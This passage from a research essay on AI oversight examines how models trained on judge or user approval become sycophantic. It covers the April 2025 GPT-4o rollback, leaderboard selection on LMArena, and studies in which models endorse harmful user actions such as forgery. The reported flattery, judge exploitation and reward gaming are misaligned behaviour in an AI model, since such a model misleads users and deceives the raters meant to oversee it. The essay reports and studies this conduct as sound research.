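The two sets of results are therefore consistent. A policy learns to argue better for both sides when it knows too little to choose the truth and its judge cannot check the answer, as happened with the consultant trained by Arnesen and colleagues. If the policy can find the truth and the judge can see the evidence, training makes the policy right more often, as it did for the Gemini model before that model began exploiting its judge. RLHF can put a model in either position, depending on the question. The first is more likely on tasks that neither the raters nor the reward model can check, which are the tasks that motivate research on oversight.

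Studies with other training methods also suggest that what a model learns from an artificial judge can carry over to people, for better or worse. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites work by Kirchner and colleagues, who trained a model to write solutions that a weaker model could check. The solutions also became easier for people to check under time pressure. The paper also cites a fact-checking study in which explanations from language models made people faster but led them to accept convincing errors. That study did not test the effects of training, but it shows why rewarding a model for convincing explanations could be dangerous.

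Another way to help raters is to show them the consequences of an answer. *RLHS* (2026) trained models to give advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses, and showed evaluators simulated outcomes before asking for feedback. These models did better than those trained with ordinary RLHF, including in human evaluations. The paper calls these tasks "consultancy settings", using the word in its everyday sense of giving advice. A rater who sees what happened after a customer bought the product has evidence that neither a consultancy judge nor an ordinary rater has.

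### When users supply the reward

People who use a deployed model also judge it. Zhang and colleagues note that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as a consultancy judge. If a developer uses users' reactions as a reward, the policy can learn to exploit users instead of paid raters.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

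An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.5 points lower than an honest one on the primary reward, but one point higher on users' ratings. The flattering reply's total lead is

lead = w₁ · (−0.5) + w₂ · 1

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the two rewards. With weights of 1 and 0.3, the honest reply wins by 0.2 points. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering reply wins by 0.1. If the strength of the penalty for drift, β, is 0.1, fully effective training would cut the odds of flattery to about a seventh in the first case and nearly triple them in the second. Neither reward has changed its verdict on flattery, but a modest change in the weights has reversed what the policy learns.

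OpenAI tested the update before release, and most of the results were good:

- Its evaluations on fixed datasets, including those of the model's behavior, looked good overall.
- In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with other users', people seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, and several worried about its tone.
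- No test before release specifically measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

OpenAI gave the users' reactions more weight than the testers' unease and released the update on April 24 and 25. By Sunday, April 27, it could see that something was wrong, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had put too much weight on short-term feedback and that the replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI had 500 million weekly users at the time.

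The people misled in this case were mainly users, and A/B tests based partly on the same kind of feedback could not reveal the problem. OpenAI says the model validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. A reply can do any of these things without making a false statement about the world. For example, it can do harm by praising a reckless decision, yet contain nothing that a consultancy experiment would count as a wrong answer.

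The episode is evidence that a model can become more sycophantic after developers start rewarding user approval. It is weaker evidence about which change was responsible, because OpenAI altered several things at once and did not report retraining the model without the thumbs-up reward. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. The A/B test had a comparison group, but it could only show that users preferred the new version, not why that version behaved as it did.

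The case also supports a distinction that the critics of Wen's study draw between ratings from users and from paid annotators. ICLR Blogposts accepts that optimizing for user feedback has already led production systems to mislead people, but doubts that Wen's experiment shows how often optimizing for annotators' ratings does the same. A user may enjoy hearing that their bad plan is good, but an annotator judging replies to somebody else's question has less reason to. OpenAI's account is consistent with this, since its older reward signals had restrained sycophancy until the update weakened them. But the company doesn't say how much of the primary signal came from human annotators.

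### Choosing models by public vote

When a developer enters several versions of a model on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) and publishes only the winner, it is using best-of-N with the site's voters, rather than a reward model, as the judge.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records covering two million votes and 243 models on Chatbot Arena. It found that the site let some developers test many private variants and withhold the scores of those they didn't release. Meta tested 27 in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the site's leaderboard for models that handle images. The site also did not guarantee that the version on its leaderboard was the one the public could use, and the paper cites the Llama 4 release as an example. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

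Part of the advantage of testing many variants is luck. To measure this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, which suggests a standard error of about 10. The expected score of the luckiest of N identical models is

true score + standard error × e(N)

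where e(N) is the average maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, about 0.56 for two models and 2.0 for 27. Entering 27 identical copies and publishing the best would therefore add about 20 points without changing a single reply. This exploits random variation in the votes and not a weakness in the voters' judgment.

If the variants differ in appeal, selection also picks out replies that people like more. Suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. The highest-scoring of 27 variants would then appear about 45 points above the average, but its true score would be about 36 points above. The researchers also entered two variants of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. They chose both because they had done well on internal tests, so the gap probably reflects both luck and voters' tastes.

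Developers can also train their models on data from Arena. The researchers fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, changing only how much of the training data came from Arena conversations.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena-style prompts | Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the win rate against Llama-3.1-8B, with GPT-4o as the judge, but didn't improve the model's knowledge. This experiment has a proper comparison group, but it doesn't show that the model learned to manipulate anyone, because the model may only have learned to handle the kinds of request that Arena users make. More than 7% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025, so familiarity with the prompts would help on its own.

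The biggest gap in the Arena evidence, for a comparison with consultancy, is that it doesn't cover whether the replies were true. Singh's group measured popularity, luck and general knowledge, but did not check whether the winning variants made more false claims. The records show that developers had the means and the incentive to optimize for human votes, but not that Llama 4 or any other model won by misleading people.

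### Measuring flattery and the taste for it

The GPT-4o update was unusual enough for OpenAI to withdraw it, but milder sycophancy seems to be common. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers. On average, the models explicitly endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did.

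The clearest comparison used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. When users described potentially harmful actions, including deception and forging a signature, the models endorsed the actions 47% of the time.

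These percentages leave out replies that took no explicit side. For the harmful actions, the median model gave an explicit verdict on only 1,432 of 6,560 statements, so an endorsement rate of 47% amounts to about one in ten of all replies. The researchers report that their conclusions hold when they count implicit endorsements too.

As with GPT-4o, the models' answers were not necessarily false. "You did what's right for you" can contradict nearly everyone else's moral judgment without misstating a fact. The survey cannot show that RLHF caused the behavior, because the researchers compared finished models with people, not with the same models before preference training.

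The researchers ran three randomized experiments to test how sycophancy affects people and whether people like it. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a model set up to be either sycophantic or not. The sycophantic model endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do. In all three experiments, participants rated sycophantic replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI did not noticeably weaken its influence on their judgment.

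In an earlier version covering two of these experiments, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that participants rated the quality of sycophantic replies about 9% higher. In the live conversations, the difference was 0.46 points on a seven-point scale. The published margin of error implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings roughly follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen rating of the sycophantic model would be higher than one of the other model about 59% of the time. This is close to how often Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF raters preferred the reply that wrongly agreed with a user (55–58%).

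The researchers assigned participants at random, so this is good evidence that sycophancy itself raised the ratings. It shows that training on users' ratings would create an incentive for sycophancy, but nobody trained a model on these ratings to see what it would learn.

In the experiments, participants who talked to the sycophantic model also rated themselves about 25% more in the right than those who talked to the other model, and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. When a developer then asks these users whether the reply was good, the model has already influenced the standard by which they judge it. Consultancy cannot capture this problem, because a consultancy score depends on a correct answer that the judge's opinion cannot change.
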